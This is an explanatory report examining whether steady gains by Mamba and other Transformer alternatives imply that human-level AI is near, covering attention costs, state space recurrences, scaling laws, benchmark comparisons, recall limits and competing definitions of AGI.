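# Does steady progress on alternatives to the Transformer mean that human-level AI is near?

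## The question and the terms it needs

The Transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It underlies ChatGPT and most other systems that write and answer questions in ordinary language. The computation it needs grows steeply as texts get longer, and since 2023 several research groups have published designs that avoid this steep growth. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton released in December 2023. Two more versions have followed. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher than a Transformer on standard language tests, in models with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

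One might infer from results of this kind that human-level AI must be near, because the alternatives to the Transformer get better every year. Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do about as well as they do it. Business Insider published a similar idea as early as 2023, in the same month that Mamba appeared, under the headline "The tech powering ChatGPT won't make AI as smart as humans. Others might." The inference depends on four claims, all of which must be true.

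1. The gain is real: the new design beats a Transformer that had the same data, equally careful tuning and the same training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training).
2. The gain holds at large scale: an advantage at 1.5 billion parameters survives in frontier models, the most capable of their time, whose developers spend many thousands of times more compute.
3. The benchmark measures progress towards human ability: extra points on the test correspond to something people can do and current systems cannot.
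4. The remaining distance is short at that rate.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A design might predict text better than a Transformer at every size and still lack some ability that the usual tests don't measure. Suppose a reader gives each claim a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. If any of them is false, Mamba's scores are poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, but it could still be near, since it might arrive by another route, such as larger Transformers with better training data.

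"Every year" slightly overstates how steady the progress has been. Lahoti and colleagues write that Mamba-2 was simpler and faster to train than the first Mamba but less expressive, meaning that it could carry out a narrower range of computations. They also say it did worse than the first Mamba when both had the same resources for running the model.

### What a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the computation on the longer text. *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023) describes this as "adding one word at a time".

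Training uses the same computation. Developers feed the model existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the right token. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, and the loss is the average penalty. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For this model it is 10, as if the model were guessing at random among ten tokens.

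Developers then train the model further, with methods that include human feedback and reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with a reward for success). After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. Sceptics often say that such a model is "just predicting the next token". *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in a publication also called Transformer, accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism and adds that models had to form complex representations of language to predict as well as they now do.

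A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it applies and how they connect. Developers can change the network's size, data and training method without changing its architecture. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had almost the same architecture as its GPT-2 of 2019 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, so a change in architecture cannot account for much of the difference between them.

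### Attention and its cost

The Transformer's distinguishing operation is called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per earlier token. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. If a contract names the buyer on page one and mentions "the buyer" on page forty, attention can put nearly all the weight on the name, so that the average is close to the name's value. Attention is very good at recall, which means finding and reproducing a particular item from earlier in the text.

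Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token. The first token takes one comparison, the second takes two, and a text of *n* tokens takes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is close to *n*²/2. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and ten thousand need about 50 million, so ten times the text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The computation for a Transformer's other operations grows only in proportion to length. Attention therefore accounts for little of the computation for a short question but much of it for a long document or a long chain of reasoning.

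Memory use grows as well. To avoid recomputing the same keys and values, the model stores them in a KV cache, and it reads the whole cache for each new token it writes. Lahoti and colleagues give quadratic compute and the growing cache as the motive for Mamba-type designs, and they put reducing the cost of running a model ahead of reducing the cost of training it. This matters to the report's question because part of what the alternatives offer is the same ability for less money, and a lower cost does not by itself make a model more capable.

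### The alternatives, and what each of them changes

State space models, the family to which Mamba belongs, replace attention with a fixed-size memory, called the state, which they update at each token. Linear attention keeps the queries, keys and values but simplifies the formula so that the contributions of all earlier tokens fit into a running total of fixed size. The two families overlap, and Lahoti and colleagues treat linear attention as a simple case of the formula behind Mamba-2. In both, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the model has to compress everything it has processed into a limited space. Many developers compromise with hybrid models, which combine fixed-memory layers with some attention layers. NVIDIA, Tencent and Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, have all published large ones.

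These are changes of architecture only, because the developers still train the model to predict the next token. The remaining families also change what the model learns:

- Diffusion language models start from a text full of blanks or noise and repair all positions over several passes, so their training task is restoration rather than continuation. The network inside is often still a Transformer.
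- Small recursive models apply one tiny network many times over to its own draft answer. Their developers usually train them on puzzles with known solutions, such as Sudoku, instead of on broad text, which makes both the plan and the lesson different.
- Joint-embedding world models, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun champions, predict a compressed description of what is missing from a scene or comes next in it, and leave out the individual pixels or words. They too often have Transformers inside.

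The distinction matters because people who doubt that larger language models will suffice disagree about why. The publication Transformer reports that some of them blame the structure of the models and others blame the way developers train them. Mamba's gains are relevant at most to the first objection. If the problem is learning from text by prediction, a state space model has the same problem, and its progress is not evidence for or against world models.

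Outsiders also cannot simply look up which of these designs the leading laboratories use. Lahoti and colleagues describe Transformer-based models as the industry standard, but Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that developers often keep the inner workings of new systems to themselves. OpenAI, for example, released few details of how it built GPT-5.5. The common claim that frontier models are plain Transformers is therefore partly a guess based on older publications and models whose designs are public. Some frontier models may already be hybrids. This secrecy also means that nobody outside a laboratory can say with much confidence how much a new architecture, rather than more compute or better data, contributed to its latest model.

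### How researchers measure a gain

A single test score for a single model size leaves open what happens at other sizes. Researchers therefore train a series of models with increasing compute and fit a scaling law to the results. A common form is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The second term is the rest of the loss, which shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size at a given compute, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it shrinks.

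In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put E at 1.9 and found an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by about 19 percent, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. They compare their figure with the 0.154 from a well-known 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which would mean that halving the removable loss takes only about 90 times the compute. Both studies concern Transformers, but they used different data and different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). The exponent therefore depends on more than the architecture, and comparing two architectures means little unless the rest of the set-up is the same.

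A better architecture can lower A, which shifts the whole curve down, or raise α, which makes the curve fall faster. Researchers put both kinds of improvement on one scale using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If the old design reaches a certain loss with 10²² FLOP and the new one reaches it with 5 × 10²¹, the gain is 2.

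Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function, f(C), because it need not be the same at every scale. The new design with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. Suppose that the new design has a smaller constant, A′, and that E and α do not change. Setting the two losses equal gives

f = (A/A′)^(1/α)

The compute C has dropped out, so the gain is the same for small and large models. Even a 5 percent cut in the removable loss corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 if α is 0.093, and about 1.4 if α is 0.154. If the new design has a larger exponent, α′, the gain grows with compute, in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′). Such an architecture could look unremarkable in a small experiment but be very valuable in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of a growing gain when the Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text with a fixed-size memory, but almost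 none for several later refinements of the Transformer.

These gains are all measured in compute. A gain of 2 means that reaching the same loss takes half as much. The formula has no term for how much more a model can do once its loss has fallen.

### What counts as human-level

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people often mean different things by the term. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

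In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed a set of levels based on how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to most earlier definitions, requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high, though probably short of 100 percent. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT one level below Competent AGI, at "Emerging AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who counted breadth and did not require reliability, argued the same year that such systems were already AGI.

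Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10 percent and adapted tests made for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The total more than doubled while one of its ten parts stayed at zero, which is a reason to be careful about projecting the trend to 100 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted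 would qualify.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert on the institute's panel expects it in 2050.

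Much of the difference comes from whom the AI is compared with. For drafting a contract, Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, few of whom have ever drafted one. Morris and colleagues would compare it with people who have the skill, and the Forecasting Research Institute with a lawyer near the top of the profession. One system could pass the first comparison years before it passed the last. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd reviewed four prominent definitions when GPT-5.4 was current and judged that AI had met none of them. One of the four, from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, requires a system to match or outperform people across almost the whole range of mental tasks, which is close to the plain sense of human-level AI.

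The definitions also differ in how much a better architecture could count towards meeting them. Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, and Burnell and colleagues also set aside how a system works. On either view, a new architecture brings AGI closer only if it adds abilities. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, lower running costs help directly, because a system that was good enough but too expensive would not qualify. The benefit for long-term memory is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs as a workaround for models that cannot store what they learn. An architecture that processes long inputs more efficiently would extend this workaround, but the model could still score zero for memory storage under their system.

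## How Mamba works and what it has gained since 2023

The rule by which Mamba updates its state and reads from it takes only two equations. In the notation that Lahoti and colleagues use for Mamba-2, they are:

h_t = α_t·h_(t−1) + γ_t·B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

### The recurrence, symbol by symbol

The subscript t is the position of the current token. Inside the network each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and x_t is one of them. The layer runs a copy of the recurrence for every number in the list. The state after token t is h_t, a list of N numbers, with N = 128 in the main Mamba-3 experiments. The share of the old state that survives is α_t, which lies between 0 and 1. B_t, also a list of N numbers, sets which entries of the state the new input goes into, and γ_t sets how strongly. C_t, another list of N numbers, sets what comes out. The layer multiplies C_t and h_t entry by entry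 and adds up the products to get y_t, which goes on to the next part of the network.

The equations come from control engineering, where they describe systems that change continuously, such as an electrical circuit. Applying them to text requires a number for how much time passes between one token and the next. This step size, Δ_t, determines both of the strengths above: α_t = e^(Δ_t·A), where A is a negative number, and γ_t = Δ_t. A large step makes the old state fade and the new token count for a lot, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged.

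In this example run, the state has only two numbers and starts at (0, 0), and A = −1. The three tokens are a name, a filler word and a question about the name.

| Token | Δ | α | γ | B | x | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 0.368 | 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) |
| Filler | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.01 | (0, 1) | 7 | (3.96, 0.07) |
| Question | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.01 | (0, 1) | 1 | (3.92, 0.08) |

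If the question token has C = (1, 0), the output is 3.92, close to the 4 that the name added. If the filler word had also had a step of 1, the first entry would have dropped to 1.47 and the output to 1.46. Small steps matter even more over long stretches. A thousand filler words with a step of 0.01 would erase almost all of the name, since e^(−10) is about 0.00005, but with a step of 0.0001 about 90 percent of it would remain.

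### Selection

In the table, the filler word got a small step and the name got a large one. Earlier state space models could not vary the step in this way because they used the same coefficients for every token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made Δ, B and C depend on the current token and called this selection.

The Mamba paper tested selection on a task called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce a few tokens scattered at random distances among irrelevant ones. S4, an earlier state space model, reached 18.3 percent accuracy. The same network with selection reached 97.0 percent, and the full Mamba design reached 99.8 percent.

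A second task tested whether a model that has seen "Harry Potter" once will predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Gu and Dao trained small two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy was still perfect at 1,048,576 tokens. No other method worked beyond twice the training length, although the attention models ran out of memory above 16,384 tokens and weren't tested further. The result shows that a selective state can hold information across a very long sequence. But the vocabulary had 16 tokens, so the state had to preserve only a four-bit answer, and the test doesn't show how much more it could hold.

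Selection made training harder. With constant coefficients, the computation is a convolution, a fixed pattern of weights that a GPU (the type of chip developers use to train these models) can apply to all positions at once. When the coefficients vary, there is no fixed pattern, and processing the text one token at a time would leave most of the chip idle. Gu and Dao's solution uses the fact that two consecutive updates combine into one update of the same form. If the first multiplies the state by α₁ and adds u₁, and the second multiplies it by α₂ and adds u₂, together they multiply it by α₁α₂ and add α₂u₁ + u₂. The GPU can therefore combine many pairs of updates at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens takes about 20 rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

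The idea of selection predates Mamba. Gu and Dao prove that, when the state is a single number, their recurrence reduces to h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_(t−1) + g_t·x_t, where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Recurrent networks had used this gate for years. Mamba's contribution was to give each channel a much larger state than those networks had while still training quickly.

### Mamba-2's link to attention

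Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published in 2024, uses a single α_t for all the entries of a state, where the first Mamba had a separate one for each entry. The simplification makes a connection with attention easy to see. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives the output as a sum over all tokens s up to the current one:

y_t = Σ (α_t·α_(t−1)·…·α_(s+1))·γ_s·(C_t·B_s)·x_s

The factor C_t·B_s compares the current token with an earlier one, as attention compares a query with a key, and x_s corresponds to the value. The product of the α's discounts the earlier token's contribution for each step since. In the three-token run, the name contributes 0.990 × 0.990 × 1 × 1 × 4, or 3.92, to the question's output. The other tokens contribute nothing because the dot product of their B with the question's C is zero.

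Attention, unlike Mamba-2, puts each score through the exponential function before forming the weighted average. The sum above has no exponential, so C_t can be taken outside it, and the model can add up the products of B_s and x_s as the tokens arrive, before it has computed any later C. The exponential makes this regrouping impossible, so a Transformer has to keep every key and value in a growing cache, which Mamba-2 does not need.

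During training the whole text is available, so the sum can be computed as a set of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. When the model generates text one token at a time, the recurrent form of the same calculation takes less computation.

Mamba and the Transformer both look up earlier tokens by matching one list of numbers against another. The Transformer stores the earlier tokens separately, while Mamba adds them together. The shared method suggests that Mamba is not a wholly different kind of machine, which matters when judging whether its progress means human-level AI is near.

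### What Mamba-3 changed

Mamba-3 changes the recurrence in three ways. The first concerns the step from continuous time to separate tokens, which engineers call discretization. The continuous equation requires the area under a curve between one token and the next. Mamba and Mamba-2 approximated it by a rectangle, using only the height at the later token. Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the heights at both ends, which is a version of the trapezoidal rule from school calculus:

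h_t = α_t·h_(t−1) + (1 − λ_t)·Δ_t·α_t·B_(t−1)·x_(t−1) + λ_t·Δ_t·B_t·x_t

The network computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When λ_t = 1, the formula is the same as Mamba-2's. In practice, the change mixes a little of the previous token into each update.

The new rule has little effect on its own. In models of 440 million parameters, Lahoti and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.72 with the rule and 15.81 with λ fixed at 1. The constant terms they added to B and C made much more difference. Without them, perplexity rose to 16.49. With both changes, they could remove a short convolution that Mamba-2 and most of its rivals include. They also found that the released code for the first Mamba had always used a cruder approximation instead of the discretization formula in its paper. *Mamba-3* gives a mathematical justification for that approximation, more than two years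 later.

The second change makes the state complex-valued. A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, and multiplying it by another complex number can rotate the pair as well as shrink it. In Mamba-3, the angle of rotation depends on the current token.

The purpose is state tracking, which means keeping count of something that changes step by step. An example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has had an odd number of 1s so far. The natural method is to flip a sign at every 1. Mamba-2's α is always positive, so it can shrink what is in the state but never flip its sign. A rotation by half a turn does flip it. If the state starts as the pair (1, 0) and rotates by half a turn at each 1 but stays the same at each 0, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes it to (−1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and finally (−1, 0). The minus sign means that the number of 1s is odd.

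Lahoti and colleagues tested this with models of one to three layers, trained on strings of up to 160 symbols and tested on strings of 256. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity, against 0.9 for Mamba-2 and 2.3 for Mamba-3 without the rotations. On arithmetic with brackets, where only the remainder after a division counts, Mamba-3 scored 87.8 and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. Mamba-2 scored 47.8 on the version without brackets, so their statement that it did no better than guessing on arithmetic is true only for the version with brackets.

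This ability is new to the Mamba family but not to neural networks. A one-layer LSTM can compute parity, as Lahoti and colleagues point out. S4 also had a complex-valued state, which designers later dropped because it didn't seem to help with language. Gated DeltaNet, a rival design from the linear attention family, also scored 100 on parity in a variant that allows negative multipliers, and it did slightly better than Mamba-3 on both kinds of arithmetic. Some of the progress from one version to the next consists of restoring, with little extra computation, abilities that earlier simplifications had removed.

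The third change, multi-input multi-output (MIMO) updates, uses hardware that would otherwise sit idle. To write a token, the GPU has to fetch the state from memory, update it and put it back, and it spends nearly all of that time on the fetching. According to Lahoti and colleagues, a Mamba update performs about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, whereas NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 295 in matrix multiplication. The ordinary single-input single-output (SISO) update adds one product of B_t and the inputs to the state, while the MIMO update adds four at once without enlarging the state.

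The state crosses the memory connection only once with or without MIMO, so the extra arithmetic adds little time. In one benchmark, an update took 0.179 milliseconds with MIMO, 0.156 without it, and 0.203 with Mamba-2. MIMO slows training more, because arithmetic is a larger part of the work there. The MIMO training code took about twice as long to run as the ordinary version.

### Memory and speed

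The saving in memory depends on the layout of the model. Suppose that a Transformer has 32 layers and that each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) of 128 dimensions each, with 2 bytes per number. Each token then adds

2 × 8 × 128 × 32 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

to the KV cache, where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. A thousand tokens take about 131 MB and a million take about 131 GB, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on the H100 that Lahoti and colleagues used.

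Now suppose that a state space model also has 32 layers, with 8,192 channels in each and 128 state numbers per channel. Its state takes

8,192 × 128 × 32 × 2 = 67,108,864 bytes

or about 67 MB, whether the text has ten tokens or ten million. The two designs need equal amounts at 512 tokens. Below that length the Transformer needs less memory, and at a million tokens it needs nearly 2,000 times as much. These figures are for one text, and a company that serves many users at once has to multiply them by the number of texts in progress.

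The time savings also grow with the length of the text. Lahoti and colleagues measured how long a single H100 took to process a batch of 128 texts and write continuations of the same length. At 512 tokens, a Transformer (Meta's Llama-3.2-1B) took 4.45 seconds and the SISO version of Mamba-3 took 4.39. At 4,096 tokens, the times were 59 and 35 seconds. At 16,384 tokens, they were 977 and 141 seconds, making Mamba-3 almost seven times as fast.

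The Transformer was the smaller model, with about 1 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, which favoured it. But its longest time is an estimate, which may count against it. The chip's memory could not hold 128 texts of that length, so the researchers multiplied a result for 16 texts by eight. When the models only processed input, the Transformer was faster at 16,384 tokens, taking 12 seconds against 16. A fixed state therefore helps mostly with writing, and it helps most in models that write long chains of reasoning or work through long tasks.

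### The record on standard tests

Gu and Dao reported that the original Mamba was the first model without attention to match a well-tuned modern Transformer at predicting text, in sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters, and that it generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. They also wrote that their model of roughly 3 billion parameters did as well as Transformers twice as large, based on an average over several tests of common sense and reading. Mamba scored 63.3 percent, while Pythia, a family of openly released Transformers, scored 59.1 percent at the same size and 61.7 percent with 6.9 billion parameters.

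Pythia was a fair choice in one way, because its developers used the same dataset, tokenizer and number of training tokens as Mamba's. But Gu and Dao did not run the same tests on a Transformer built with the strongest recipe they knew, which they had used for the text-prediction comparison. The four-point lead over Pythia could therefore come partly from improvements that a Transformer can also adopt.

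The comparison in *Mamba-3* is better controlled because Lahoti and colleagues trained every design themselves, in four sizes, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives the average accuracy over seven tests in percent, with perplexity in brackets.

| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3 SISO | Mamba-3 MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 42.8 (16.89) | 42.9 (16.76) | 43.2 (16.52) | 43.4 (16.59) | 43.5 (16.46) |
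| 440 million | 49.6 (13.03) | 49.6 (13.00) | 49.7 (13.01) | 49.8 (12.87) | 51.0 (12.72) |
| 880 million | 52.8 (11.42) | 53.4 (11.35) | 53.7 (11.37) | 54.4 (11.23) | 55.3 (11.11) |
| 1.5 billion | 55.4 (10.51) | 55.7 (10.47) | 55.8 (10.45) | 56.4 (10.35) | 57.6 (10.24) |

The tests include choosing a sensible way to continue a short description, answering school science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. At the largest size, Mamba-2 beats the Transformer by just 0.3 points on these tests. Only Mamba-3 MIMO reaches the full lead of 2.2 points, and its gains at that size are largest on the harder science questions (44.5 percent against 40.4).

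The architecture may not account for all of the 2.2 points. The researchers made another part of the MIMO model smaller to keep the number of parameters equal, but they did not keep training compute equal, and MIMO performs more arithmetic per token. The SISO version, which leads the Transformer by 1.0 point, is closer to a like-for-like comparison. The training recipe also came from the earlier Mamba-2 work. A Transformer specialist might have chosen different settings for the Transformer, though there is no direct evidence that this would have changed the result.

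Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise. One of the seven tests, OpenBookQA, has only 500 questions, so a one-point difference there means five questions. Perplexity is steadier because it averages over a very large number of tokens. When perplexity is converted back to loss, Mamba-3 MIMO leads the Transformer by 0.026 at 180 million parameters, 0.024 at 440 million, 0.028 at 880 million and 0.026 at 1.5 billion. The lead stays about the same across this narrow range of sizes. Later sections discuss how it might change in models hundreds of times larger and how much compute it is worth.

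Mamba-3 also needs less memory for the same quality. In a separate experiment with 440-million-parameter models, the MIMO version with 64 state numbers per channel matched the perplexity of Mamba-2 with 128. Halving the state may well matter more to a company that pays to run a model than gaining a point or two on a test.

### Limits that both kinds of model share

Being able to compute parity does not make a model able to do harder kinds of state tracking. One example is working out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups. The model has to combine the swaps in sequence. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal studied this type of problem in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. According to a summary by Lahoti and colleagues, the paper showed that state space models with limited numerical precision can solve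 only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Most theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

The rotations in Mamba-3 don't solve the problem, because their order doesn't affect the result. Turning a pair of numbers by 30 degrees and then by 50 is the same as turning it by 50 and then by 30, but swapping the first two cups and then the second and third leaves them in a different order than doing those swaps in reverse. Lahoti and colleagues therefore limit their claim to simpler tasks, with parity as the main example.

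These limits don't favor the Transformer, because theorists have placed Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision in the same class. A state space model seems to update a running record as an LSTM does, but in a single pass it has no more power on such problems than a Transformer. This is the illusion in Merrill's title. The reason is closely related to what makes Mamba fast to train. A GPU can combine the model's updates in pairs, which means the computation isn't truly sequential.

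Both kinds of model can overcome this limit by writing out their reasoning. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the number of successive operations grows with the length of the answer. For the cups, the model can write down the new order after each swap. It then needs only the last order it wrote and the next instruction, which either network can handle in one pass. Proofs about a single pass therefore don't determine what a reasoning model can do. But the limit they describe means that ten thousand swaps need at least ten thousand written steps, which a model with a fixed state can write using less computation.

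A fixed-size state makes this harder because the model has to find the next instruction in a list that may be thousands of tokens back. If the state has already lost that instruction, writing more text doesn't recover it.

### What a fixed memory loses

A simple counting argument shows that some loss is unavoidable. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of n tokens. Once V^n is larger than 2^b, at least two texts must lead to the same state. If asked to repeat the text, the model gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Samy Jelassi and colleagues made an argument of this kind in a 2024 paper, *Repeat After Me*. The argument does not apply to a Transformer, whose cache grows with the text.

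With realistic numbers, though, the limit is high. The 67 MB state in the earlier example has about 537 million bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so the counting argument rules out perfect copying only beyond about 31 million tokens. Actual models fail at lengths of a few thousand tokens, so something other than this limit must explain those failures.

A likely explanation is interference between stored items. In the earlier example of a state with two entries, suppose nothing fades and the model stores the value 4 with B = (1, 0) and the value 10 with B = (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first item with C = (1, 0) returns 4 × 1 + 10 × 0.6, which is 10 instead of 4, because the second B overlaps with the first. Items stay fully separate only if their B's are at right angles to one another, and a state with 128 entries per channel allows at most 128 such directions.

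Overlap affects attention much less because attention weights each key by the exponential of its score. If two keys score 20 and 12, the first gets nearly 3,000 times the weight. Gated DeltaNet addresses the same problem by correcting what the state already holds in a given direction before adding something new. From the start, Gu and Dao described attention as effective because it does not compress the text at all, and a recurrent model as only as good as its compression.

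Lahoti and colleagues tested recall in their 1.5-billion-parameter models on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the length used in training. Two of the six tests, SWDE and FDA, require the model to extract stated facts from web pages and US Food and Drug Administration documents, respectively. The other four are question-answering tests. All scores are percentages.

| Model | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | DROP |
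|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 67.5 | 31.7 | 26.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 28.5 | 23.4 | 40.1 | 64.5 | 26.5 | 27.4 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 36.3 | 29.3 | 41.7 | 64.5 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-3 SISO | 58.5 | 65.9 | 47.0 | 64.8 | 33.4 | 27.0 |

On FDA the Transformer scores about two and a half times as high as Mamba-3 SISO. The gap is much smaller on TriviaQA, possibly because a model can answer many of the general-knowledge questions from what it learned in training. Averaged over the six tests, the Transformer scores 46.6 percent, Mamba-3 MIMO 37.4, Mamba-2 35.2 and Mamba-3 SISO 35.1. SISO improved on Mamba-2 by 0.7 points in the standard tests but made no progress here. MIMO improved by about two points but remains nine points behind the Transformer. Someone who looked only at the standard averages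 would conclude that Mamba had overtaken the Transformer and would miss a large weakness in a skill that matters for work with contracts, code or medical records.

The Transformer also failed when texts were longer than any it had been trained on. In a test of finding one planted fact in a long stretch of other text, it scored zero on all three versions of the task at 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. Mamba-3 SISO scored 88, 51 and 34 percent. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the cause is how their Transformer encodes token positions. This failure is easier to fix than a shortage of memory, because developers can train a Transformer on longer texts, but it shows that a growing cache doesn't guarantee good recall.

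The hybrid in the last row of the table has one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. It averages 49.4 percent on the recall tests, higher than the Transformer, and matches Mamba-3 SISO's 56.4 percent on the standard tests. Unlike pure Mamba-3, it needs more memory as the text gets longer, though the growth is slower than a Transformer's. With attention in about a sixth of the layers, the cache in the earlier example would take roughly 22 GB at a million tokens instead of 131 GB.

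However, the same hybrid model scored only 36, 9 and 9 percent on the planted-fact test at 4,096 tokens. An extra normalization step (a rescaling of the layer's outputs) raised these scores to 100, 96 and 57, but cut the FDA score from 65.9 to 52.4. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Gu and Dao, call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive, but they still predict that developers will use fixed-memory layers mostly in combination with attention.

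## The view that better architectures bring human-level AI close

The optimistic view combines three claims: that architectures are improving, that a much larger architectural gain is still to be found, and that human-level AI will therefore come soon. Hardly anyone argues that Mamba itself will replace the Transformer and keep improving until it reaches human level, which would be implausible if fixed-memory layers mostly end up inside hybrids. Mamba's record supports the first claim, at least in small models. The third is harder to defend, and several people who sound as if they hold the whole view don't draw that conclusion.

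### Who holds which part

Soon after the first Mamba paper, some writers on AI safety conjectured that developers could build AGI from about five types of neural network block, including the Transformer and Mamba. They would combine these with a few dozen conventional algorithms and a dozen or two software tools, such as theorem provers. The writers expected the Transformer to remain in use because companies have invested so much in it and it is so good at recall. Their conjecture covers the components of AGI, but not when or whether anyone will build it.

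The best-known prediction of another large gain comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In early 2026 he bet that someone would find an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", as Dubach quotes him in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Altman was probably speaking at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon, on 14 February, since Dubach describes the audience as a room of students, but the student newspaper's report of that talk does not include the remark. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took it as an admission that scale alone won't produce AGI, and pointed out that Altman did not claim to have found the new architecture. According to a commenter on Marcus's post, Altman had been asked which neglected area of AI now resembles OpenAI in 2016, and he added that models had finally become smart enough to help with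 the search.

Altman's other statements suggest that the remark was not a retreat. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told students that those in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, in about 2028. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that he also said at Stanford that it was "quite misguided" to bet against the scaling of language models. He expects both AGI and a large architectural gain, but he has not said that AGI depends on the gain. He also runs a company that needs investors to believe in its prospects, and he defended its heavy spending in the TreeHacks talk.

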